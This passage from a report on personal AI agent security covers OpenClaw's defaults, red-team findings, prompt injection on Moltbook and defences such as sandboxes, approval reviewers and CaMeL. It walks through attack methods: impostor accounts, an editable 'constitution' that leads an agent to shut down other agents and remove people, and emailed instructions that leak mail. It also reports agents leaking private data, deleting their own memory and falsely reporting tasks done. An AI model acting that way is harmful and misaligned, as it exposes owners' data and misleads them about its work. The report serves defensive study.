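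Researchers have measured risky content on Moltbook in several ways. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for language that tells agents to do something. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used a language model to classify posts as harmless, toxic, manipulative or malicious. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, and Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, searched for patterns typical of attacks.

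| Study | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | At least one cue from a word list, such as "use", "run" or "should" | 18.4% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February | Toxic, manipulative or malicious content | 18.28% |
| 10a Labs | The same posts | Malicious content only, such as scams, stolen credentials or harmful commands | 1.48% |
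| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments over nine days | A match for one of seven attack types | About 3% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 2,615,098 posts from 27 January to 14 April | A match for one of 11 prompt injection patterns | 0.35% |

The two figures of about 18% are similar only by coincidence. Manik and Wang's word list also flags harmless advice, such as a tip to use a particular tool. Most of the content that 10a Labs counted as harmful was in its "manipulative" category, which included flattery and hostility towards humans. The company says this category may be too broad.

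The 1.48% figure is the best estimate of how common technical attacks were, because a cybersecurity specialist reviewed the posts that the model had flagged as malicious. It amounts to 3,378 posts in 17 days. Some contained instructions to install an unknown skill, run a command or send the agent's model traffic through a stranger's server. An agent that read 100 randomly chosen posts would have come across one or two malicious ones on average. The lower figure from Gautam and colleagues covers only prompt injection and misses attacks with unfamiliar wording.

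Agents sometimes warned each other. Manik and Wang found that posts with instructions drew a higher share of warnings than other posts, although approval was more common than warning across all posts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues classified 7.5% of replies to attack posts as defensive and 4.9% as compliant, while another 17% discussed the attack as a philosophical question. None of these studies could show whether an agent that replied compliantly then ran a command or changed a file on its owner's machine.

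Conversations on Moltbook also looked very different from those in the AgentWorm trials, where an infected agent could spend eight turns persuading a newcomer. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post, and only 0.09% were two or more levels deeper. Only 4.1% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions. A worm would have had to succeed with a single post or comment, or move to private messages.

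### How much of the activity came from people

Many Moltbook accounts may not have been independent agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous accounts from those influenced by humans. An OpenClaw agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while posts prompted by a person should be less regular. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by humans. The rest were unclear.

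The method is approximate, since a busy agent or an unreliable server can also produce irregular posts. Li tested it using a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li interprets as a sign that accounts run by people returned first. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Li attributes a high share of autonomous accounts after the restart to heartbeat agents returning before people did. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain.

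The evidence of coordinated accounts is stronger. Li found that four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments, often within seconds of each other. Three of them, EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, also published three of the four highest-scoring attack posts in the study by Zhang, Mei and colleagues. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that attack posts scored six times higher than normal ones and concluded that the site rewarded attacks. Some of those votes may also have been artificial, because the top post had 730,718 upvotes in a dataset of only 27,269 agents.

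Copied text can also look like a worm when a person is responsible for it. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found the same message about creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 agent names. They attribute it to a coordinated operation with many accounts. Public posts alone can't show that a worm spread, because researchers would need evidence that an agent read the message, changed its own files or behaviour, and then sent the message on without its owner's involvement.

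### Worms outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a self-spreading attack on personal agents outside a laboratory. The known ClawHub campaigns did not rely on infected agents to infect others.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. People could notice a large outbreak from the repeated messages it would leave in group chats, but one among a few agents might go unnoticed, especially if the worm did no other damage.

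In October, Anthropic warned that AI agents might be months away from copying themselves across everyday household devices, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV or oven* (2026). Scientific American describes a related worm that researchers built with a freely available AI model and kept in an isolated virtual environment. The worm uses the model to find weaknesses in each computer it attacks. Such a worm doesn't need to manipulate a personal agent, so it could also infect computers without one.

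## Does the fault lie in the design or in the way people set it up?

None of the public OpenClaw settings files that AgentWorm found had the sandbox turned on. OpenClaw ships with the sandbox off, so most of those owners had probably kept the default. The maintainers defend the default based on an assumption about who uses the agent, and many disputes about OpenClaw's security are about whether that assumption fits an assistant that reads mail from other people.

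### One trusted owner

In late February 2026, OpenClaw's documentation assumed a single trusted operator for each gateway. It now also allows a team whose members trust each other. OpenClaw does not promise to protect the people who share a gateway from one another.

Anyone who is allowed to message an agent can use its tools. If an owner lets a flatmate message an agent that can open bank statements, the flatmate can ask for the statements. Giving each person a separate conversation keeps their chats apart but does not limit what the agent will do for them. For people who don't trust each other, OpenClaw recommends separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

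The maintainers also use this model to sort security reports. They accept a report if it shows a way past a boundary that the software is supposed to enforce, such as a login check, a tool policy or the sandbox. They close reports that assume hostile people on a shared gateway, as well as complaints that shell commands run without approval, a behavior they call "intentional UX" (user experience).

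OpenClaw's security policy now excludes fewer prompt injection attacks. On 8 February, it put all of them out of scope. The same page listed Jamieson O'Reilly, who had run the "What Would Elon Do?" experiment, as the project's head of security and trust. The current rule excludes a prompt injection unless it also gets past a policy, a login check or the sandbox.

GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an advisory from May, concerns an injection risk that did count as a vulnerability. OpenClaw let the agent change some gateway settings and protected the sensitive ones with a list that the maintainers updated by hand, but the list fell behind as the software gained new settings. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, a manipulated model could save changes that affected which commands ran or where credentials went. OpenClaw's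 documentation now describes the opposite arrangement, in which the agent can change only a short list of permitted settings.

If an injected instruction made an OpenClaw agent forward its owner's mail with a tool it was allowed to use, the maintainers would close a report of it as "not a vulnerability." This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, but the label should not reassure anyone, because the owner's mail would still have been exposed. The project does take prompt injection seriously, since its trust page lists protection against it among the engineering goals.

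### Twenty researchers against six agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested what happens when many people can talk to such agents. They gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break the agents. The study describes ten cases in which something went wrong and six in which the agents mostly resisted the attacks or worked well together. It aimed to show that such failures could happen, so it gives no failure rates.

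Several agents gave strangers private data. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to that person, and later the full text of nine messages. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number contained in an email. When someone asked for the whole email, Jarvis supplied it, including the number and bank and medical details.

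Another researcher changed their Discord display name to the name of Ash's owner. In a channel they had already used to talk to Ash, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that exchange and accepted the name. It then deleted the files that held its memory, persona and tool settings, and accepted a new administrator.

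In a slower attack, the researcher proposed writing a "constitution" for the Discord server with Ash. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text and later added "holidays" with special rules. Ash followed the rules and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it shared the link with another agent without being told to.

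Some failures came from ordinary requests. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting mail. With the sender's approval, it wiped its own mail setup instead and reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still on the provider's server. When asked to monitor a file, Ash started two scripts with no stopping point and said the monitoring was set up.

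In another test, two agents instructed to answer each other kept talking for at least nine days. The loop shows that agents may not stop on their own, but it used only about 60,000 tokens, fewer than the maintainers estimate a single heartbeat uses in a long main session.

The agents resisted most of the familiar tricks. They refused instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags, and a request to forge an email's sender.

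### Steinberger's reply

Steinberger objected on OpenClaw's blog that the researchers had run the agents with administrator rights, broad shell access, disabled guardrails and no sandbox, and had then written as if this were the default setup.

Most of this agrees with the paper's account of its method. The agents had unrestricted shell access and no limits on their tools, and some had administrator rights. The first version disclosed these choices but did not explain that they departed from OpenClaw's defaults. In a revised version, Shapira and colleagues say so, and add that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. They now call their setup a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system".

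The complaint about the sandbox is weaker. According to a copy of OpenClaw's security policy, the sandbox is off by default, so ordinary users don't get one either. The researchers' agents at least ran on separate virtual machines, away from anyone's personal files. The revised paper may concede too much. It lists the agents' ability to edit their own instructions as a departure from the defaults, but one paragraph earlier describes it as a normal part of OpenClaw.

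Steinberger's better argument is that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, and the researchers opened theirs to twenty people who were trying to break them. In a default installation, the pairing code would have stopped the impostor on Discord, unless the owner had already approved that account. Ash's disclosure of the 124 emails also began with someone the access rules would normally keep out.

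Shapira and colleagues connect the impostor's success to a fundamental weakness, the model's inability to separate instructions from data. But they suggest a much more ordinary fix, putting the owner's permanent account ID in the agent's instructions. They point out that some platforms have no such ID. Where one exists, checking it in the gateway would be stronger because the check would not depend on the model.

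Other findings hold up even if the owner controls Discord perfectly, because the messages came by email, and an email address has no pairing code. The person who asked Ash to delete a secret used email, as did a researcher who sent about ten attachments of roughly 10 MB each until the mail server stopped working. Varonis's test agent, Pinchy, also gave away passwords and customer data in response to email alone.

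The false report of success and the endless scripts don't require an attacker, because an owner could make the same requests. An owner who believes that an email is gone or a short task has ended has no reason to check.

The constitution attack involves faults in both setup and design. Access rules would have kept the researcher from proposing the document in chat. But an owner might well tell an agent to follow a team's shared guidelines, and anyone who can edit those guidelines can then direct the agent.

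Ash, the agent in most of these failures, ran on Kimi K2.5. A stronger model might have avoided some of them, but the study can't show how many.

### Someone who sends email is not a user

OpenClaw's documentation acknowledges that prompt injection can happen even if only the owner can message the agent. The one-owner model therefore limits who may give the agent orders, but other people's text can still influence it.

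The software accepts control commands only from approved senders, and it marks email as outside text. But if the model follows an instruction in an email anyway, the sender has used the agent's tools just as an approved contact could, even though the owner never agreed to trust that sender.

Approving senders one at a time works for chat, where an owner may have only a few contacts. It would make an email agent much less useful, since the agent would miss messages from new senders, such as a child's new teacher or a new client. Even an approved sender may forward text that somebody else wrote.

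Group chats have a similar gap. By default, OpenClaw includes quoted messages and earlier posts in the context, even when their authors are not approved. An unapproved person cannot start a run, but their message reaches the model when an approved member replies to it. A stricter setting filters this text out. The maintainers treat reports about the default as suggestions for hardening, not as vulnerabilities.

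An owner who lets the agent read email is not misusing it, because OpenClaw offers a Gmail trigger and promotes the school inbox as a first use. The project treats uses that its documentation advises against as out of scope, but that rule can't reasonably cover a use the project advertises.

Steinberger advises groups to split agents and credentials wherever the level of trust changes. The same advice makes sense for one person's inbox. The documentation suggests having a separate agent with few or no tools read outside content and pass a summary to the main agent. But the owner has to set this up, and the summary may still contain a stranger's instruction in different wording.

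Opening a powerful agent to twenty strangers is a setup mistake, but the risk from reading email comes from the design. Other agents besides OpenClaw have this risk too. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which analysed OpenClaw's February code, calls OpenClaw highly representative because companies often copy or build on influential open-source projects.

### What an owner gets without changing anything

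Both sides of this dispute can be right about the software, because one may be describing how it is set up by default and the other what it can do. OpenClaw can run an agent in a sandbox, but it doesn't by default. The table shows settings from OpenClaw's documentation and security policy.

| Setting | Default | Stricter choice |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | From the same machine only, with a token or password | Keep the default |
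| Direct messages from strangers | A pairing code, and the model does not see the message | A fixed list of senders, or no direct messages |
| Quoted text from people without approval | Included in the context | Filtered out |
| Sandbox | Off | On for all sessions, or for all except the main one |
| Shell commands | Run without approval | Ask first, or block them |
| Changes to gateway settings by the agent | A short list of permitted changes | Block the tool |

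The defaults strictly limit who can reach the agent but let the agent itself do a great deal. This makes sense if every instruction comes from the owner, who would find it tedious to approve their own requests. It makes much less sense when the agent reads a stranger's email, because the email gets past the checks on who can reach the agent, and few checks then limit what the agent does.

The Register criticised version 2.0 for leaving the sandbox off and storing secrets unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary. The criticism of the sandbox is accurate, but the headline is harsher than the release deserves. Pogorelec reports that guided setup now blocks network installations that would expose OpenClaw without authentication. TechSpot also lists an option to restrict file access to the workspace,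 and one-time approvals that expire when an automation changes its behaviour.

A restriction on file access helps only if it is turned on and covers every route to a file. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises a user's test of version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its configured workspace, although it refused one request to create a file there. It could also run shell commands, so limiting only the file tools would not have confined it. This was one person's test with a very small model, and it did not measure how easily an outsider could manipulate the agent.

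OpenClaw's built-in security audit warned the tester that combining a small model, web access and no sandbox was a critical risk. An owner who never runs the audit would not see this warning. OpenClaw also recommends turning off web search, web fetching and the browser for any agent that has powerful tools and doesn't need web access.

In explaining the project's choices, Steinberger writes that hardening OpenClaw for shared use has already removed some features for regular users. He also argues that no program with tools, credentials and plugins can be safe by default. The documentation describes OpenClaw as both a product and an experiment, and advises owners to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later. But the default settings for shell commands and the sandbox give wide access and leave the owner to narrow it.

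OpenClaw publishes a hardened configuration that blocks shell commands, file tools and automation tools. This would stop an agent from fetching mail with a command-line program, as the one in Walsh's experiment did. A less drastic option for the project would be to make the existing sandbox mode that covers every session except the main one the default. A run that starts with an incoming email would then normally begin inside the sandbox, while the owner's conversation would work as before.

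Default settings matter most to people who can't judge the risk themselves. Fortune (2026) pointed out that average users are unlikely to fully understand OpenClaw's security problems. Version 2.0 postpones the more complex settings during installation so that new owners can start chatting sooner. Many will probably never go back to change those settings.

### Warnings from authorities, and use at work

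The Dutch data protection authority has warned people not to use OpenClaw on systems that hold privacy-sensitive data, according to CoClaw's *The OpenClaw Security Nightmare*. China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, has also warned about OpenClaw. The Dutch warning is far stricter than advice to change some settings. Almost every inbox contains sensitive data, so anyone who followed it would have to give up using OpenClaw as an email assistant or run it on a separate machine with an account that holds little of importance.

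OpenClaw's guidance for companies allows more risk. A team may share an agent if its members trust each other and use it only for work. The company should give the agent a dedicated machine or virtual machine, user account and browser profile, and should never sign it in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account. These measures would limit what a successful injection could reach, but the company data the agent needs for its work would still be exposed.

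An employer can also forbid OpenClaw on work computers, but a ban may be hard to enforce. Seri, of Zafran Security, conceded to Fortune in February that there was little chance of suppressing people's curiosity about such a system. According to the same article, large companies would probably adopt it slowly. Steinberger now says that companies run OpenClaw in production and help secure it. In November, Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, still described major security challenges for businesses.

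Version 2.0 makes shared use easier. An owner or administrator can let others read a live session, suggest changes, work on a draft or take part directly. Pogorelec reports that these controls are not a security boundary, in line with the one-owner model. If a company used this standard OpenClaw feature to give full access to a contractor it did not entirely trust, its setup would be close to the one Steinberger criticised in *Agents of Chaos*.

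## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Some defences are meant to stop attackers from fooling the model, for example by training it to ignore planted instructions. Others limit what the model can do if an attacker succeeds.

Training and filters leave the agent's abilities intact, so the owner gives up little, but an attack that gets past them can use all of those abilities. A limit on what the agent can do, such as read-only access to a mailbox, also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it always removes some function because it applies to the owner's requests too.

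### Stopping the attacker's text

A well-trained model is the easiest defence to add, because the owner only has to choose and pay for it. In the best published result, every attack on Claude Opus 5 in a web browser failed. Training works less well against emails that contain no recognisable order, such as those carrying MemGhost's false facts or a polite request from an impostor.

A detector is a separate program or model that checks outside text before the agent reads it. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) also describes firewalls between the agent and its tools, which check what goes in and out. Detectors can catch crude attacks, but GhostWriter's polite messages nearly always got past a detector.

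Attackers can also practise against a detector. Xu and Chen cite PISmith, a system that uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) to find stronger injections. A stricter detector would catch more of them but also block more genuine mail, since ordinary emails often contain requests. Both defences are worth having because they reduce the number of attacks that the other measures must contain.

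### Limiting what a fooled model can reach

Limits outside the model also help when there is no attacker. In the deleted-inbox case that Ying and colleagues cite, a mail login without permission to delete would have protected the inbox even after the model lost the owner's instruction.

Of these limits, a sandbox has the clearest measured result. In the AgentWorm trials, it stopped every infection by discarding all file changes, but this would also erase an assistant's useful notes. If the owner lets the agent keep some files, an attacker can try to plant text in them.

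A separate computer or virtual machine keeps the owner's personal files away from the agent even if the agent's software has a flaw, but the owner has to pay for or maintain another machine and move files to it by hand. A separate user account on the same computer is cheaper but weaker, because both accounts share one operating system. Neither option protects the online accounts that the owner connects to the agent.

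The same idea works for email. An owner can give the agent its own address and set a mail rule that forwards only messages from the school or a few clients. Bank notices and password resets then never reach the agent, so an attacker whose injection succeeds has much less to steal. But the agent will also miss important messages from anyone the rule doesn't cover.

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do in the accounts it uses. With a read-only calendar key, for example, a fooled agent can't change appointments but can still reveal them. The service has to offer a suitably narrow permission, and many services combine several powers in a single permission.

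### OpenShell and NemoClaw

OpenShell, open-source software from the chip company NVIDIA, combines several of these limits by running agents in sandboxes. NemoClaw installs OpenClaw inside OpenShell and adds ready-made rules for it. NVIDIA (2026) released NemoClaw as an early preview in March and in May still described it as not ready for production use.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes what happens when a program in the sandbox tries to contact a server:

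1. The program has no direct route to the internet, so its request goes to a supervisor outside the agent's control.
2. The supervisor identifies the program and compares its digital fingerprint with the one it recorded when the program first ran.
3. It looks for a rule that allows this program to reach this server and port. Without such a rule, it blocks the connection and shows the request to the owner.
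4. If the owner has added rules about individual requests, it also checks what the program wants to do there, such as read or delete.
5. It replaces a stand-in credential with the real key, but only for servers and paths where the owner has authorised that key.

These checks would have blocked the HiddenLayer attack at several points. Both the script's download and the half-hourly visits to the attackers' server would have needed a permitted address. The fingerprint stops an attacker from replacing a permitted program with another of the same name.

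At the fourth step, OpenShell by default only logs requests that break these rules and still forwards them, according to NVIDIA. This lets an owner test the rules without breaking the agent. But an owner could easily overlook the setting, and until they switch from auditing to enforcement, the agent can delete data at a permitted service even though a rule forbids it.

OpenShell also limits which files the agent can access and what its processes can do. It uses Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, to hide every folder that the policy doesn't list and to make system folders read-only. The agent runs without administrator rights and cannot use system functions that often help programs escape a sandbox. An owner has to recreate the sandbox to change these limits, so the agent can't relax them during a run.

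The protection that network rules provide depends on which services the owner permits. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* warns that each permitted address is a possible route for stolen data. The ready-made Outlook rules give the agent access to email, and the Telegram rules let it write to any chat its bot can reach. If a planted instruction makes the agent forward private mail through Outlook, the supervisor allows the connection because a permitted program is contacting a permitted server. Only a narrower rule about the request itself could stop the forwarding.

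NemoClaw's levels of network access include these three:

| Level | What the agent can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | A short basic list, plus services the owner adds | More blocked requests and manual setup |
| Balanced (default) | The basic list and several public sources of software packages and AI models | A fooled agent can install a malicious package |
| Personal | Almost any address through the two standard web ports | A fooled agent can send data almost anywhere without asking |

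The name of the "Personal" level could mislead the owner of a personal agent. NVIDIA recommends this level only for trusted work with trusted data, and says to assume that any web page or workspace file could trigger outside traffic. An agent that reads strangers' email doesn't meet that condition, because it handles untrusted data. An owner who chooses Personal has to create a new sandbox to return to a stricter level.

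Memory poisoning remains possible at every level. NemoClaw lets the agent change its own OpenClaw settings and state, and NVIDIA advises owners to rebuild the sandbox from trusted files after a suspected attack. NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* says NemoClaw adds no protection against prompt injection and leaves this to OpenClaw.

NemoClaw's documentation explains the controls in detail but gives no attack success rates. Running NemoClaw requires at least 8 GB of memory, 20 GB of disk space and a container system such as Docker. The hardware requirements are modest, but many people who want an email assistant don't know enough to write good rules.

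### Asking the owner first

Approval prompts let the agent keep a dangerous ability while the owner decides when it may be used. OpenClaw can ask for approval before every shell command, only before commands missing from an approved list, or never. A good prompt would show the owner what will change, where data will go and whose request led to the action. A shell command often shows none of this, especially if it only runs a script whose contents the owner can't see.

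Shan and colleagues tested an approval layer on OpenClaw. It lets known safe commands through, checks the rest against 35 patterns, uses a model to judge their intent, and sends high-risk ones to a person. Depending on the model, 19% to 92% of the attacks failed with the layer, compared with 17% to 83% without it. The layer stopped up to eight attacks that had succeeded without it.

The bottom of the range barely moved, so human approval did not protect every weak model. One reason may be that people can reject only the actions that earlier checks refer to them. For example, Shan and colleagues treat the command that displays a file as safe because it changes nothing. But that command can display a private key, which the agent may then send out in a later step. Ying and colleagues describe an agent that reads a login key, compresses it and posts it to a server. An approval prompt that covers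 only one of these steps may look routine.

The number of prompts is another problem. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally asks for approval before acting outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from use within OpenAI. A person would have had to answer 720 prompts, about one for every 14 actions. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of them, so a person who agreed with it would have approved about 100 requests for each one they refused.

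People respond to approval prompts by turning them off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had approved every command that starts with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program without asking. One user had permanently approved a command that starts Codex with no approvals. Ordinary owners are unlikely to be more patient than these employees of an AI company. Trębacz and colleagues also say that tired users approve commands they don't understand, but they don't measure how often.

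An approval given in a hurry can stay in effect for a long time. According to OpenAI, Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. In NemoClaw, an approved address stays open until the owner destroys the sandbox, so an approval given during the day also applies to every background run that night.

Lecture slides from UT Austin suggest a narrower kind of approval. The software prepares the exact action, computes a fingerprint of it, and accepts the owner's approval only for that fingerprint. If the agent then changes the recipient or the file, the approval no longer counts. This would address the flaw that Trail of Bits found in OpenClaw, where the program could check one thing and use another, but it wouldn't help an owner who approves the wrong action.

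If a command needs approval during a background run and OpenClaw can't reach the owner, it blocks the command by default. This is safer, but an overnight email summary will fail if the mail program is not on the approved list. The owner can approve that program in advance and leave other commands blocked. Approving a general tool such as Python would remove most of the protection.

### A second model as the reviewer

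Codex can send approval requests to a second AI agent instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the main agent still works inside the sandbox and requests approval only for actions the sandbox doesn't allow, such as contacting a blocked website or editing a file outside it. The reviewer reads a short record of the conversation, the relevant tool results and the proposed action, then approves or rejects the action and gives a reason.

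Separating the reviewer from the main agent helps because the main agent tries to finish the task and may treat a blocked action as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action is acceptable. After a rejection, Codex tells the main agent to find a safer method or ask the user, and not to look for a way around the decision. Codex stops the run after three rejections in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

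Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer with GPT-5.4:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests from OpenAI staff's use of Codex | Approved 99.1% |
| Artificial injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploaded data | Blocked 99.3% |
| Injection cases of all types, including deletion and tampering with data | Blocked 90.2% |
| Artificial cases in which the agent went beyond its task | Blocked 90.3% |

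Auto-review interrupts people about 200 times less often than manual approval. In a sample of 10,000 actions, it rejected seven. The main agent found a safer method in four of these cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

The 99.3% figure is the best measured result for this kind of defence, but it covers only three types of harm. Across all types, the reviewer let through almost one case in ten. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of these cases were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. That may be true for a coding project with backups, but an owner might consider the loss of personal mail more serious.

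The combined protection could still be very strong. If an attack fooled the main model 2% of the time, the reviewer missed 0.7% of the resulting actions, and the two failures were independent, about one attack in 7,000 would succeed. However, the reviewer also reads tool results, which may contain the attacker's email, so the same text could mislead both models. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

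The reviewer also never sees most actions. In the sample, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. If an agent's memory files are in a folder it is allowed to edit, it can save a false note there without review. If the owner has given a mail tool standing permission to send, an attacker may also be able to steal private mail without review.

According to OpenClaw, an owner can use this reviewer for sessions that run through Codex by choosing the ["auto"] setting for commands. The "full" setting removes all approvals. In May, OpenClaw normally started Codex without approvals and with full access to the machine, so owners have reason to check the setting. If an owner combines the reviewer with OpenClaw's own sandbox, Codex itself still runs outside the sandbox, so OpenClaw turns off several of Codex's tools and extensions.

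### Planning before reading

A stronger approach keeps the attacker's text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison proposed an early version in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich turned the idea into a working system, CaMeL, which they described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

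Suppose an owner asks the agent to find the meeting time in the school's latest email and add it to the calendar. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. The planning model reads only the owner's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the time and creates a calendar entry.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a date and time in a fixed format.
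4. The interpreter records where that value came from and who may see it. Anything the program calculates from the value keeps this record.
5. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the records against a security policy. The policy might allow a time from an email to enter the calendar but forbid the program from sending a private file to an address from the same email.

A planted instruction to forward the inbox has no effect on the plan, because the planning model never reads it. The second model may treat the instruction as genuine, but it has no tool for sending mail. This protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack.

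The fourth step, provenance tracking, addresses an attack that separation alone would not prevent. If the owner asks the agent to send a document to the address in an email, sending is already part of the plan, so an attacker only has to supply the wrong address. Provenance tracking records that the address came from an outsider, so the policy can block the action or require the owner's approval.

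CaMeL can't verify that the school's email states the correct time. If the plan is only to show the owner a summary, an attacker can also make the second model write a false one. The guarantee covers the actions and data flows that the policy forbids, and someone has to write a policy that matches what the owner wants.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a small loss for such a strong limit, but it would be larger for an owner who often says "deal with whatever this email asks", because the planner can't write the steps without the email's contents.

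Later systems try to make planning more flexible. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, describes FIDES, which lets the planner keep choosing steps during a task. FIDES replaces untrusted text with a variable name that the planner can use without reading the text. When the planner needs an answer from the text, a separate model can return it in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which gives an attacker far less room to influence the planner than a paragraph would.

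Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the page before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026), the planner prepares a complete set of possible steps before it sees any page. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models. A hostile page can't add steps, but it can still steer the agent down the wrong prepared path by imitating the conditions that lead there.

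ZoneClaw, the OpenClaw version that separates trusted and untrusted memory, completed about 95% of its tasks. CaMeL was tested on different tasks, so this score does not show that ZoneClaw is more useful. Together, the results suggest that separation reduces task completion slightly when tasks are predictable and much more when each step depends on the last page the agent read.

### Keeping false facts out of memory

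The agent's memory needs the same record of sources, and that record has to survive when the agent summarises its notes. A simple rule is to give each new note the lowest trust level of anything the model read while writing it. If the agent summarises 20 notes and one came from a stranger, the whole summary becomes untrusted.

This rule is safe but wasteful, because one email can lower the status of everything the owner said that day. The software can avoid some of this waste by summarising the owner's words and outside claims in separate model calls, but the agent may then fail to connect related facts, such as the owner's question about a meeting and the school's answer. Asking the model to label each sentence afterwards would preserve more connections, but the labels would again depend on the model's judgement.

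An approval queue lets the user mark useful outside facts as trusted. In the earlier file-protection experiment, a rule to ask before saving held up nearly all the harmless notes along with the hostile ones. A queue would be easier to use if it showed each proposed note beside the original sentence and its sender. The agent could still mention unapproved claims in answers, as long as the software didn't let it act on them.

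Version history helps the owner recover after a successful attack. The software saves the memory files before each run, so the owner can see what changed and restore an earlier copy. The copies have to be stored where the agent can't edit them, or an attacker could use the agent to change them too. Restoring the files doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

Detectors try to reduce the number of notes that need a person's attention. Roy and Basu (2026), in *MemSentry*, describe one that accepts a proposed note, holds it for review or quarantines it. It calculates a risk score:

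*R* = 0.25(1 − *T*) + 0.30*s* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*d* + 0.10*r*

Here *T* is trust in the source, *s* is how dangerous the text seems, *a* is the extent to which the source lacks access to what the note affects, *d* is the expected damage to security, and *r* is the share of the system the note could affect. Each runs from 0 to 1. MemSentry quarantines a note if *R* reaches 0.70. It also quarantines every note from an unverified outside source, whatever the score.

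Roy and Basu trained MemSentry's text classifiers on 700 scenarios written by GPT-4 and used another 300 for the main test. MemSentry caught every outside attack with each of the four text-classification methods. The rule about outside sources guarantees that result, so the result is weak evidence of how well MemSentry detects lies.

The test also doesn't measure MemSentry's main drawback for a personal agent, which is that it quarantines every note from an unverified outsider, even a harmless one from a new teacher or client. With the best classifier, MemSentry accepted every harmless note in the test, so none of them can have come from an unverified outsider.

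Trusted sources create the opposite problem. If *T* is 1, the first term is zero, and MemSentry also sets the expected damage to zero. The other three terms add up to at most 0.60, so no note from a fully trusted source can reach the quarantine score. Any that look dangerous go to a person instead.

MemSentry would probably class the accountant's false address as an ordinary fact, with *s* at 0.10. If the source had full access, the score would be at most 0.13, well under the acceptance limit of 0.30. MemSentry depends on correct source labels, so the address could get past it if the agent had already turned the stranger's claim into its own trusted note.

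Roy and Basu also tested the methods on ten pairs of nearly identical notes that differed in one important detail, such as whether the responsible person had approved a change. The best method judged both notes correctly in only three pairs, and the classifier with the highest overall accuracy did so in none.

Roy and Basu describe two other detectors. MemAudit runs after an agent has done harm and looks for the memory that caused it. A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that different memories lead to and looks for outliers. An outlier can also be a correct new fact, so A-MemGuard might at first flag the accountant's real change of address.

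NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys* (2026) describes a scanner in NemoClaw that checks what the agent is about to write to its memory or workspace for 14 patterns typical of secrets. This would catch many carelessly saved keys but no false facts. NVIDIA acknowledges that the scanner misses encoded secrets and that a shell command can write to a file without going through it.

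### An email agent before and after hardening

The table below compares two setups for an agent that summarises new email every hour and drafts replies. The "before" column describes a typical OpenClaw agent with its default shell and sandbox settings and full access to the mailbox. The "after" column combines measures from the sections above.

| Permission | Before | After | What the owner loses |
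|---|---|---|---|
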